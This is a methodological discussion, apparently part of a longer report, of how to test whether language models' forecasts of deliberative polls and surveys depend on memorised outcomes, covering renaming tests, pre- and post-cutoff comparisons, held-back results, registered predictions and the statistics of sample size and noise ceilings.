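The obvious way to test whether a known outcome affects a prediction is to hide the case's identity and see whether the prediction gets worse. Researchers have used this method more in finance and fact-checking than in the study of deliberation, and their results show two ways it can go wrong.

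The model may recognise a case even when it is disguised. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a test in which models read news with the company's name removed and had to pick the company out of four similar ones. Commercial models were right 62 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for a guess based only on how much news each company generates. This shows that removing the name often failed to disguise the company, though not that the models remembered how its shares performed. A deliberation may be even easier to recognise because its topic can be unusual. For example, few countries have held a citizens' panel on a half-built nuclear plant.

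Hiding the name can also remove information that a good forecaster would use. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it should have had no outcomes to recall, yet its estimates were less accurate when the transcripts were anonymised. News of 10,000 layoffs, for example, can mean different things at a struggling retailer and a profitable technology company. Wu and colleagues warn that without a comparison from after the cutoff, researchers may mistake this loss of information for the removal of leaked outcomes.

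Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to separate the two effects. They asked Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims, mostly from around 2020, as true or false, with and without the names in them. Without the names, the share of true claims it judged true fell from 42 to 13 per cent. This drop barely showed in overall accuracy, which fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 per cent, because the model now called almost everything false and most of the claims were false.

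Lu and Setiawan then ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before nearly all of the claims. With the names hidden, it correctly recognised 69 per cent of true claims, up from 39 per cent. To check that each model wasn't just defaulting to one answer, they compared the change in confidence on true and false claims. Qwen3-14B became less confident that a claim was true in both cases, but the drop was three times as large for true claims. For GPT-2-XL, the change was nearly the same for both. They conclude that most of Qwen3-14B's drop came from memory.

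The control is a good idea, but the old model, GPT-2-XL, may be too weak to support that conclusion. It was right less often than a rule that calls every claim false, so it may also have been unable to use the legitimate context that a name provides. The masking was also crude. One true claim was that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19. The software mistook the disease for a person, so the masked version described a vaccine against a person. Qwen3-14B's confidence in the claim fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but a careful reader who remembered nothing about 2020 might also have rejected the masked version.

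### A renaming test for deliberations

A renaming test for deliberations therefore needs a disguise that keeps the relevant facts, a check that the disguise works, and comparison cases whose outcomes the model can't have read. No published study of a deliberative poll has combined all three, so the procedure below is a proposal based on the work above.

1. Choose several published deliberations and several comparison cases of the same kind. Run recall probes on the published ones and record what the model knows about each.
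2. Write a fact sheet for each case with the background that a well-informed forecaster would have had before the event, such as the country, the cost, the history of the dispute and the opinion polls. Leave out the result and anything that happened later.
3. Make a second version of each sheet with new names, dates and places. Alter distinctive figures slightly, without changing their meaning. A plant that is 28.8 per cent complete could become "just over a quarter complete" in both versions.
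4. In a separate session, show the model the disguised sheet and ask which real case it describes, first as an open question and then as a choice among similar cases. Revise the sheet if the model picks the right one more often than the clues should allow.
5. Have the model predict every case in both versions several times, using the same method as the main test. A result for persona agents doesn't carry over to direct forecasts.
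6. Add a version of the published cases in which the prompt states the real result. If the predictions hardly move even then, the method makes so little use of known outcomes that a leak is unlikely to matter.

The tester then compares the error with and without the disguise:

estimated effect of leakage = (*R*ₚ − *N*ₚ) − (*R*ₖ − *N*ₖ)

*R* is the average error with the case renamed, and *N* is the average error with its real name. The subscript p stands for published cases and k for comparison cases. Suppose renaming raises the error from 8 to 14 points on published cases and from 9 to 12 on comparison cases. Renaming itself then accounts for about 3 of the 6 points added on published cases, and leakage may account for the other 3. This calculation assumes that the names of both kinds of case carry equal amounts of fair context. The names of famous cases may carry more, so the tester should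 match published and comparison cases as closely as possible on publicity before the event.

Predictions can change without the error showing it, as in GPT-6-luna's first survey, so the tester should also record whether each prediction moved towards or away from the published result. Repeated runs with the same name show how large a change must be to exceed the normal variation between runs.

| Published cases after renaming | Comparison cases after renaming | Most likely meaning |
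|---|---|---|
| Worse | About the same | The model was probably using outcomes it had read |
| Worse | Worse by a similar amount | The disguise removed useful context, with no sign of leakage |
| About the same | About the same | The outcomes had little effect, provided the model did not recognise the cases |
| Better | About the same | The names were misleading the model, perhaps through false memories or stereotypes |
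| Any change | Not tested | Leakage and lost context can't be separated |

Shin-Kori belongs in the last row. Even if the model identifies none of the disguised cases, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* warns that masking can leave subtler forms of memory intact. For example, a model could apply a pattern from published panels to a disguised case without identifying it. The comparison cases are the hardest part to obtain, because they must be real deliberations whose results could not have been in the model's training data.

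## Testing on unpublished and held-back outcomes

The surest way to rule out recall is to score a model on outcomes that cannot be in its training data. These are either outcomes that nobody had published when the developer trained the model or outcomes that their owner keeps private for testing. Nobody appears to have run a large test on deliberations with either kind. The best-developed precedent comes from survey experiments.

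### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, such as two messages about vaccination, and then ask everyone the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, August 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could predict these effects. The study used 70 preregistered experiments on representative American samples, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 answered as a range of imaginary participants in each condition, and the predicted effect was the difference between its average answers. Predicted and real effects correlated at r = 0.85.

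Of the 70 studies, 37 had become public before GPT-4's training cutoff and 33 had not. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results was 0.74 for the public studies and 0.90 for the others. For studies whose author GPT-4 could not guess, the correlation was 0.69.

The final version appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, as the German newspaper taz reports in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* It covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the cutoff. GPT-4 was much less accurate on a second collection of 15 very large studies. It also predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones, which the economist Steve Bickley stresses in a commentary.

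The correlation was higher for studies GPT-4 could not have read than for the published ones. If its accuracy had come from recall, the correlation should have been much lower for the studies it could not have read, so this is strong evidence that GPT-4 could predict such effects without having seen them. But the comparison doesn't measure how much leakage helped on the published studies, because the two groups contain different experiments. For example, leakage could have raised the correlation for the published studies from 0.60 to 0.74 and still left it below the correlation for the other group.

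Noise alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the true effects in both groups. If 60 per cent of the variation in measured effects was real among the published studies and 90 per cent among the unpublished ones, the observed correlations would be:

0.95 × √0.60 = 0.74 and 0.95 × √0.90 = 0.90

These percentages are invented, but the two groups probably differ. Most of the 70 experiments came from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme that runs survey experiments for academics. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) followed 221 TESS studies and found that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* covered later TESS projects and found a much weaker tendency. Larger effects are easier to distinguish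 from noise, so this difference should have favoured the published group, but other differences or chance must have outweighed it.

"Unpublished" also needs a careful definition. According to NORC, which runs the surveys, TESS puts the results on its website after a one-year embargo, whether or not the researchers have written an article. A tester who searched only for journal articles could count a study as unpublished when anyone could already download its results.

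The 33 studies were a clean test of GPT-4 only because of its training cutoff, so the result doesn't carry over to newer models. Training data for a 2026 model could include the 2024 working paper, any articles that followed and the data TESS has since released. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, lists the developers' stated cutoffs as June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. It used only papers from after June 2026 because telling a model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably.

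The GPT-4 study's result doesn't carry over to deliberation either. A survey experiment measures people's immediate response to a short text, and a prompt can include the whole text. A deliberative poll adds days of discussion with strangers and answers from experts, and a prompt can't include what the participants and experts said unless the tester has a transcript. For testing predictions of deliberation, the study is most useful as a design to improve on.

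### Comparing outcomes from before and after a cutoff

Many researchers score a model on outcomes published before and after its cutoff, then attribute any drop on the later ones to leakage. But the two sets may also differ in topic, as they do in DeliberationBench for GPT-4o mini, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Of the benchmark's 65 proposals, 31 come from polls on taxes, benefits, climate and voting whose results were public by then. The other 34 come from Meta's forum, whose results came out in April 2024, and all concern chatbots. If GPT-4o mini did worse on those 34, it might be because its training data included the earlier results, or because that data contained less about what Americans think of chatbots.

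Finding no drop in a model's success rate on later outcomes is also weak evidence against leakage. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's success rate in earlier periods, which its training data might have covered, with its rate in later ones. The rates were 74.4 and 72.8 per cent, a difference of 1.6 points (95 per cent interval −5.3 to 8.5). The researchers point out that the two sets of periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so the interval does not limit how much leakage could have contributed.

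The wording of the questions can also affect whether accuracy drops after a model's cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, tested eight models on 1,643 multi-step questions that a language model had written from theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher for papers from after each model's cutoff (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 3.8). On fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of some of the same papers, three models did worse for papers from after their cutoffs, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Three older models, tested on a related set of papers, did worse by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

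Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting the material kept the models from recalling it. A deliberation question is harder to disguise by rewriting, because "support fell" is the right answer however the question is worded. A split based on exact percentages may show a drop in performance when a split based on directions does not, so a tester should report both.

Matching can remove some of the differences between tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, and compares the two groups of tasks only within the same level of difficulty. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on easy tasks from after it, but on medium and hard tasks it did better after the cutoff. There are only 40 tasks across the six combinations of period and difficulty, so some of the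 averages are very uncertain. The 42.1, for example, has a margin of 21.4 either way.

For deliberations, it is important to match the topic, the starting level of support and the size of the real shift. The direction of a large shift is easier to predict, and a group of outcomes with a wide range of shifts tends to produce a higher correlation. Whoever does the matching should not have seen the model's predictions, or they could choose pairs that give the answer they expect. Matching also discards every outcome that has no close partner, which is a serious loss when there are only 65.

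Testers can also use outcomes from after the cutoff to check the leak detector itself, which requires no matching. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) used 1,942 forecasting questions settled before the cutoffs of all three models it studied and 827 settled after all three cutoffs. When web search is off, any leak that a detector reports on the later questions must be a false alarm. A tester could check the recall probes in the same way by running them on a few new deliberations.

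### The same outcomes, predicted by older and newer models

A better test compares different models on the same outcomes. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used a survey whose results came out in February and April 2024. One of the four models, GPT-4o mini, had a stated cutoff before those dates, and the other three had cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025. If the three models with later cutoffs reproduced the survey's figures for individual countries almost exactly and GPT-4o mini did not, that would point to memorisation. The researchers also changed or removed facts in the prompt to see whether the predictions depended on them.

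The weakness of this design is that newer models may simply be better forecasters. To allow for that, a tester needs a second set of outcomes that neither model could have read:

estimated effect of leakage = (*O*ₚ − *N*ₚ) − (*O*ᵤ − *N*ᵤ)

*O* is the average error of the model with the older cutoff, and *N* is that of the model with the newer one. The subscript p stands for outcomes published between the two cutoffs, and u for outcomes still unpublished at both. Suppose the older model's average error is 12 points on both sets, while the newer model's is 7 on the published set and 10 on the unpublished set. The newer model's general advantage is then 2 points, and leakage may account for the other 3 points of its 5-point lead on the published set. The newer model may also have been trained on ordinary polls and news from between the cutoffs, which it can legitimately use, so the topics in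 the two sets should have received similar amounts of coverage.

Testers could try this with Meta's 2023 forum. Zhang and colleagues list two versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with cutoffs of October 2023 and July 2024, which fall before and after the release of the forum's results. DeepSeek published the older version only in January 2025, so the model could have learned the results during fine-tuning, and testers should run a recall probe first. Meta's Llama models would be a poor choice because Meta had the results before their release.

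Comparing large groups of models instead of a matched pair brings back the problem that models differ in ability. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to separate models whose training could have included a given benchmark (exposed) from those whose training could not (clean). In a set of 12 models, nine of the 11 benchmarks had no clean model. In a larger set of 69, the only clean models were a few old, weak ones, and the estimated effect of exposure on one mathematics benchmark changed sign depending on how Xiao and Cheng averaged it. They got a stable estimate only from a benchmark released midway through the range of training cutoffs, where clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

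Leakage can also change which model looks best, but only if some models benefit more than others. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 models on original exam questions and on paraphrases, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997, although contamination can still raise the scores themselves. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used forecasting questions, and its ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with its ranking on 94 clean ones. The gap between cloud-hosted and locally run models also shrank from 35.8 to 8.9 per cent.

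One likely reason for the contrast is that most exam benchmarks are older than all the models, whereas forecasting questions are settled before some models' training cutoffs and after others'. Recent deliberations resemble the forecasting questions, so a ranking of models on them could be badly wrong. Since 46 of the 94 clean questions were new, the researchers also recalculated the gap on the 48 from the original set. A tester who adds new outcomes should do the same, so that a change in the questions isn't mistaken for an effect of leakage.

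### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the real shifts at 0.7 on published outcomes, and a tester wants to detect a fall to 0.5 on unpublished ones. The usual standard is a two-sided 5 per cent test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of independent outcomes needed in each group is:

n = 2 × [2.8 / (atanh 0.7 − atanh 0.5)]² + 3 ≈ 158

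The function atanh puts correlations on a scale where their chance error depends almost entirely on the number of outcomes. The 2.8 combines the 5 per cent standard (1.96) with the 80 per cent chance of detection (0.84). Turning the formula round gives the smallest fall that a given number of outcomes could reliably detect:

| Independent outcomes per group | What a correlation of 0.7 must fall to |
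|---|---|
| 158 | 0.50 |
| 65 | 0.35 |
| 32 (65 proposals split in half) | 0.13 |
| 6 (12 topics split in half) | −0.89 |

The last two rows describe DeliberationBench, the largest benchmark of its kind so far. Outcomes from the same panel are related, so its 65 proposals are equivalent to between 12 and 65 independent ones. A standard approximation divides the number of proposals by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the average number of proposals per topic and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same topic. With k = 5.4 and a guessed ρ of 0.3, the result is about 28. Reaching the equivalent of 158 independent proposals would take about 68 such topics in each group.

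The same calculation applies to the survey experiments. If each study counted as one independent result, the gap between 0.74 and 0.90 would be about two standard errors, so chance could explain much of it.

Comparing two models on the same outcomes can reduce the number of outcomes needed. Both models tend to miss an odd or noisy outcome, and the shared error cancels when the tester subtracts one model's error from the other's. If this difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across outcomes, detecting a 3-point leakage effect would take 2 × (2.8 × 5/3)² ≈ 44 independent outcomes in each set. That is still more than any single deliberative poll supplies, so a serious test would have to combine outcomes from several organisers.

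### Keeping results out of reach

Testers who wait for outcomes that happen to be unpublished depend on other people's schedules. An organiser can instead agree to hold back some results to keep them out of training data. No deliberation body is known to have done this for a test of language models, but PreFer, a Dutch data challenge, shows how it can work.

PreFer asked teams to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using earlier answers from the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch household survey. Teams submitted their code and trained model instead of their predictions, and the organisers' platform ran them on the hidden data, according to PreFer's *Submission, evaluation, and winners*. The 2023 survey wave, which completed the outcomes, became available only after the challenge ended. PreFer (2024) gave teams fake data in the same format so they could check that their code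 ran. In the part of the challenge that used population registers, teams worked inside a secure system. Only summary figures such as accuracy could leave that system, after staff at Statistics Netherlands had checked them, according to PreFer's *For general audience and media*. *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* reports that more than 150 people took part, so the arrangement can work at a reasonable scale.

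A custodian for deliberation data would hold the results, run the model and release only the score. If the model can be downloaded, the custodian can keep the whole test on its own computers. The developer of a closed model won't hand over its weights, so the custodian has to send the questions to the developer's servers. It should send them through an account whose terms rule out training on prompts, never include the results, and do the scoring separately.

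Persona agents also raise a consent problem, because their prompts contain participants' personal details, and consent to ordinary research may not cover this use. In December 2025, the American research project Tesserae added a note to its *Data Sharing* page barring any use of language models on its data, because participants had not consented to it. Forecasting the panel's average directly avoids the problem, because it requires only the question and the background.

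There are several ways to decide what to hold back:

- **Delay everything.** TESS's one-year embargo exists to give researchers the first use of their data, but it would serve a tester equally well. The five months between Meta's 2023 forum and its results would have been enough for a test too.
- **Withhold a later survey wave.** Some organisers survey participants again months after the event. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used this approach with an American household survey, testing a version of ChatGPT with a cutoff of April 2023 on a 2021 wave released in October 2024. People also have to register to get the data, which makes it less likely that a web crawler collected them.
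- **Withhold some of the questions.** A poll with 47 proposals could publish 35 and keep 12. The published results may hint at the rest, so whole topics are safer to withhold than single questions.

If organisers withhold topics, they should choose them at random before anyone sees the results. Otherwise they will probably publish the striking results and withhold the dull ones, which would recreate the differences between published and unpublished survey experiments. Random choice also allows a much stronger test. Once developers have trained new models on the published half, any difference in accuracy between the two halves, beyond what chance would produce, must come from publication. With enough topics, chance differences in difficulty would average out. If training on the published half also improves a model's predictions for the withheld half, the comparison will underestimate the total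 effect of leakage.

Before the event, an agreement with the organiser should settle which results stay private and until when, who may see them, which models the custodian will run and how often, and what happens if something leaks. The custodian can also publish a cryptographic hash of the results file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the results come out, anyone can use the hash to check that they are the ones the custodian used for scoring.

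### What public assemblies owe the public

A serious objection to holding results back is that it puts testing a language model ahead of the purpose of a citizens' assembly, which is usually to advise a government or parliament. Assemblies are often publicly funded, and their members give up weekends because they expect their conclusions to matter. In Ireland, a year's delay would have kept the assembly's votes on abortion from the parliamentary committee that considered the issue next. Delay could also damage trust, since people who disliked the result might suspect that officials had changed it in the meantime.

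The objection rules out holding back the recommendations themselves, but an assembly or poll produces much other data that no decision depends on. Organisers could publish every recommendation and vote count on the day and hold back the averages by age group, the answers to a members' questionnaire or a follow-up survey. These are useful validation targets because a model trained on the headline results would still have to predict data it has not seen. Organisers of a deliberative poll can hold back more than those of an assembly, because a poll includes more questions.

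Organisers who publish only some of the results shouldn't withhold anything that would change how people read the published ones, such as evidence that one group rejected a recommendation that the panel as a whole supported. They should announce from the start what they are withholding, why, and when they will release it. Choosing the withheld items at random also helps, because it gives people less reason to suspect that the organisers hid embarrassing results. Panel members should know about the plan before they agree to take part.

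If an assembly votes on a single yes-or-no question and nobody surveys its members, the vote is the only outcome. The public should have it at once, so the tester can't hold it back and has to obtain the model's prediction before the event.

### How a clean set wears out

A set of clean outcomes doesn't stay clean, because the training cutoffs of newer models eventually pass the date the outcomes were published. Scale AI's *SciPredict*, which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, drew all its questions from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. By October 2026, all eight models listed in *BioStudyBench* had later stated cutoffs, the earliest being September 2025, so each could have read at least some papers from the period *SciPredict* covers. Reports of a score on such a set therefore need to include the test date and the exact model version.

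Companies also retire older models. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, the published version of the climate study, used Claude Haiku 4.5 for a late addition because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Haiku. A tester who wants a model from before a given date should download an open-weight one and keep a copy.

Repeated scoring makes held-back data a less reliable test, even if the data stay secret. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a prompt on 40 held-back questions about the direction of a shift, and every version has a true accuracy of 60 per cent. The standard error is about 8 points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74 per cent by luck. In practice the versions will share many errors, so the inflation will be smaller. PreFer showed scores from intermediate submissions on only three dates,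 but it used each team's best score from any submission to help decide who went on to parts of the second phase, so luck could have had some effect on who advanced.

Scores can also reveal answers that the custodian has never released. A team with unlimited submissions can change one of its 40 predictions at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After 41 submissions, it knows every answer. To prevent this, a custodian can limit each team to a few attempts, round the scores, and keep a final set on which each model gets a single run.

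Secret outcomes can also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues expect that many of the questions in DeliberationBench will soon need new polls. A secret result from 2023 may be absent from a model's training data and still be a poor guide to what a panel would conclude now.

Custodians should therefore score models against each batch of held-back outcomes only once or twice, then publish it and replace it with newer results. Publishing the batch keeps the promise to the public and lets other researchers check the scoring. This works only if organisers keep holding deliberations and agreeing to set some results aside, and the number of new deliberations limits the number of clean tests.

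## Collecting new deliberation data after the predictions are fixed

A tester who can't get enough unpublished results can commission a new deliberation, or join one that an organiser is already planning, and have the model predict the outcome first, so that the outcome can't be in its training data. A registered prediction is one that the tester fixes and time-stamps, together with the model version and prompt, before the outcome exists.

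As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a registered prediction of a real deliberation. Jang and colleagues' Shin-Kori study came nine years after the panel met. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, personality questionnaires and an election.

### The procedure

1. Choose questions that no similar panel has considered and that pollsters have seldom asked. Check the organiser's own earlier surveys too.
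2. Agree the final wording, answer scale, briefing materials and scoring rules with the organiser.
3. Develop the prompt on old deliberations, then freeze it along with the exact model version and settings. Switch off web access.
4. Generate the predictions, keep the model's raw answers and calculate the baselines. Deposit everything, including the scoring code, in a public registry that records the date.
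5. Hold the deliberation, with a control group. Keep the predictions from participants, moderators and experts until the last questionnaire is in.
6. Run the registered code once. Publish the score whatever it is, with the result for every question and a list of departures from the plan.

The choice of questions matters because testing a model on familiar ones overstates its accuracy. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested digital twins, persona agents that each imitate one real respondent. Their THESEUS system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

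Even before the result exists, a web search could turn up the opening survey or a participant's post from the event, and the tester would no longer know what the prediction was based on.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may see the panel's starting opinions. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) recorded belief changes in 391 people and found that models could not predict their later positions without knowing their initial ones. The tester can register two sets of predictions, one before anyone surveys the panel and another after the opening survey but before the participants meet. The first set tests whether the model can forecast the panel's final opinions without knowing the starting ones, and the second tests whether it can forecast the change.

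A public registry is better than a private record. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers saved their predictions with a timestamp and a cryptographic hash in their own project repository, and they point out that these are local records. A team could save ten different predictions this way and later reveal only the best, and the hash wouldn't show that the others existed.

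Predictions cost much less than a panel, so it makes sense to register predictions from several models, using both direct forecasts and persona agents. The tester should name one combination of model and method in advance as the main test. Otherwise, the best of a dozen attempts will look like a success even if it did well only by chance.

### A registered test on a Baltimore survey

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) followed most of this procedure with an ordinary annual survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. They wanted to know whether simulated answers could help researchers choose which questions to ask. They gave GPT-4.1 a demographic profile of each of 1,271 people who took part in 2025, along with that person's answers to 258 questions. On 8 July 2026, before the next survey began, they registered predictions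 for 22 questions that had not been in the 2025 survey. Then 1,161 residents answered those questions.

Predicted and actual average answers had a rank correlation of 0.71, which measures only how well the predictions ordered the questions. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 0.34 to 0.90, because there were only 22 questions. The median error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers had rank correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19, although Bafna and colleagues added these baselines after the main analysis.

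The figure of 0.71 includes a correction made after registration. A coding error had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. The predictions exactly as registered give 0.62, which is the figure to use for a strict test. Bafna and colleagues corrected the error using the stored answers, without generating new ones or using any 2026 data, and they report both versions. The correction did change one conclusion. The model's ranking of differences between full-time workers and unemployed people missed the registered threshold before the correction (0.43) and passed it afterwards (0.57). A trial run of the scoring code on invented answers might have caught the mistake before registration.

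Registration also doesn't guarantee that questions are new. Ten of the 22 had appeared in the 2024 survey. Leaving them out raised the correlation to 0.80, so memorization of the earlier results doesn't explain the model's success. Six other questions, which Bafna and colleagues had set aside for a separate check, turned out to repeat the 2025 wording exactly. Every simulated respondent with a valid 2025 answer to one of these questions repeated that answer. The predicted averages were within 0.03 of the real ones because residents' answers had hardly changed.

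The predictions of group differences are the study's closest equivalent to an opinion shift. The simulated respondents got the direction of the difference between city and county residents right on 86 per cent of 21 questions, and did equally well for Black and White residents. For conservatives and liberals, they were right 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The predicted sizes were much less reliable. When Bafna and colleagues ranked questions by the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, only the city–county ranking was significantly better than chance. A test of opinion shifts should therefore register separate scores for direction and size.

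### Questionnaires, an election and other new outcomes

Another prospective study, "Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models", used personality questions. Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy published it in *iScience*, according to The Jerusalem Post. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports the design and results. GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the DSM-5, a manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and another from an astrology textbook. It then estimated the average answer to each question on a five-point scale before 600 people answered. The estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones.

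These people's answers did not exist when GPT-4 made its estimates, so it can't have recalled them. But newly written questions can still resemble old ones. TechRadar reports that answers to the astrological questions fell into patterns similar to personality dimensions that psychologists have measured for decades. A high correlation is also easier to get when a questionnaire mixes statements nearly everyone accepts with ones nearly everyone rejects. Neither result involves people changing their minds.

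Persona agents faced a harder test in an election in the English constituency of Makerfield. The University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* reports that researchers had six models vote on behalf of 42,265 simulated residents, built from census data. Four of the six predicted a win for Reform UK. Labour won with 54.8 per cent, and Reform got 34.5 per cent. All six models had the same briefing and the same simulated voters, but their figures for Reform ranged from 38.5 to 80.5 per cent.

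The researchers posted their forecast, *Simulating the Makerfield by-election with LLMs*, after voting closed but before officials announced the result. They note that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus had put Labour's chance of winning at 88.3 per cent. Evidently, the information needed for a good forecast was available, but most of the simulations did not use it. A tester planning a deliberation could also ask human forecasters to register predictions, to give the model a more demanding baseline than "no change".

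Other tests used new outcomes but did not register predictions before those outcomes existed. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with real Americans on nearly 300 questions from three surveys. The gap averaged 12 percentage points and exceeded 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the simulations of two surveys each began the day after the corresponding real survey ended. The researchers used the third survey to choose the settings and simulated it over several weeks.

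Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of Trump fell from 37 per cent in January 2026 to 34 per cent in April, but the simulated figure was 46 per cent both times. A model can therefore be wrong about people's starting opinions before it predicts any shift from deliberation.

The second is that simulated people know too much. Fifty-two per cent of real respondents could identify a right that the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 98 per cent of simulated ones. Bafna and colleagues found the same problem with local knowledge. Their model predicted that 4 per cent of residents would know nothing about the neighbourhood of Homeland, but 56 per cent did. Simulated people who already know what is in the briefing can't learn it there, which may be one reason they change their minds differently from real people.

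The most encouraging result comes from an economics paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), which had models read researchers' plans for experiments and forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers, all released after the models' cutoffs. It reports small errors across a range of interventions. Since many interventions have little effect, those errors should be compared with the errors from forecasting zero every time. The design would suit deliberation well, because a briefing book and a questionnaire describe a deliberation event in much the same way as a research plan describes an experiment.

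### How precisely one panel measures a shift

A new panel gives only an estimate of how the wider population would have shifted. Suppose 500 participants rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after deliberating, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error of the average shift is:

2.5 / √500 ≈ 0.11

This assumes that participants change their minds independently, but members of a discussion group hear the same arguments and influence one another. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike the changes are within groups than between them. With groups of 12 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the standard error grows to:

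0.11 × √(1 + 11 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

The 95 per cent interval then extends about 0.27 points either side of the measured shift. The 500 participants provide as much information as 323 independent ones would.

The standard deviation of 2.5 and the intraclass correlation of 0.05 are both assumptions. The first is realistic, because individual answers to the five statements about the other party at America in One Room moved by 2.09 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 if the changes followed a bell curve centred near zero. A tester should estimate the intraclass correlation from earlier events whose data show which discussion group each participant was in.

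Shifts on those five statements ranged from almost zero to 1.41 points. A standard error of 0.14 is small next to a shift of 1.41, but a shift of 0.30 is only about two standard errors from zero. A true shift has to be about 0.39 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. Subtracting the change in a control group of 500 raises the standard error to about 0.18 and the detectable shift to 0.50. Many of the effects a model has to predict may be smaller than 0.50 points.

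Averaging several questions makes the estimate more precise. Wali and Tayyab give an interval of −0.33 to −0.09 for the participants' average shift of −0.21 on the five statements, which implies a standard error of only 0.06. Their calculation allows for differences between people and between questions but not between discussion groups, so the interval should probably be somewhat wider.

### The noise ceiling

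If an organiser drew two panels at random from the same population and ran the same deliberation weekend for both, their average shifts in opinion would still differ. With a standard error of 0.14 for each panel, the typical difference would be about 0.16 points. A model that predicted the population's true shift exactly would still miss a single panel's result by about 0.11 points on average. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could be expected to get.

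For correlations, the ceiling depends on how much the true shifts vary between questions. If *T* is the standard deviation of the true shifts and *s* is the standard error of each measured one, then:

expected correlation between two panels = *T*² / (*T*² + *s*²)

ceiling for a perfect forecast = the square root of that

With *T* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.14, two panels would correlate at 0.93 and a perfect forecast would reach 0.96. With 100 people per panel instead of 500, the correlation between panels would drop to 0.72 and the perfect forecast's score to 0.85. A forecast that scored 0.70 would then be much closer to the best possible score.

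Sampling error also limits how well forecasts of direction can score. If the true shift is +0.1 and the standard error is 0.14, the measured shift will be negative about one time in four, and a correct forecast will count as an error. The registration should therefore state how the tester will score shifts too small to distinguish from zero.

The best way to measure the noise would be to run two panels on the same topic, but a tester with only one panel can split it. Bafna and colleagues randomly split their respondents in half 1,000 times and correlated the halves across questions. They treat this correlation as the ceiling for a model's score. On that basis, GPT-4.1 did about as well as possible on differences between full-time workers and unemployed people, where the halves correlated at 0.55 and the model scored 0.57.

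That comparison makes the model look better than it should. A perfect forecast would correlate with the full sample more strongly than one half correlates with the other, because half a sample is a noisy predictor and the full sample is a less noisy target than a half. If *h* is the correlation between halves, a standard correction puts the ceiling on the model's correlation at √[2*h* / (1 + *h*)], though this is only approximate for rank correlations.

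| What the model ranked | Correlation between halves | Corrected ceiling | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answers | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| City–county differences | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black–White differences | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Full-time–unemployed differences | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservative–liberal differences | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

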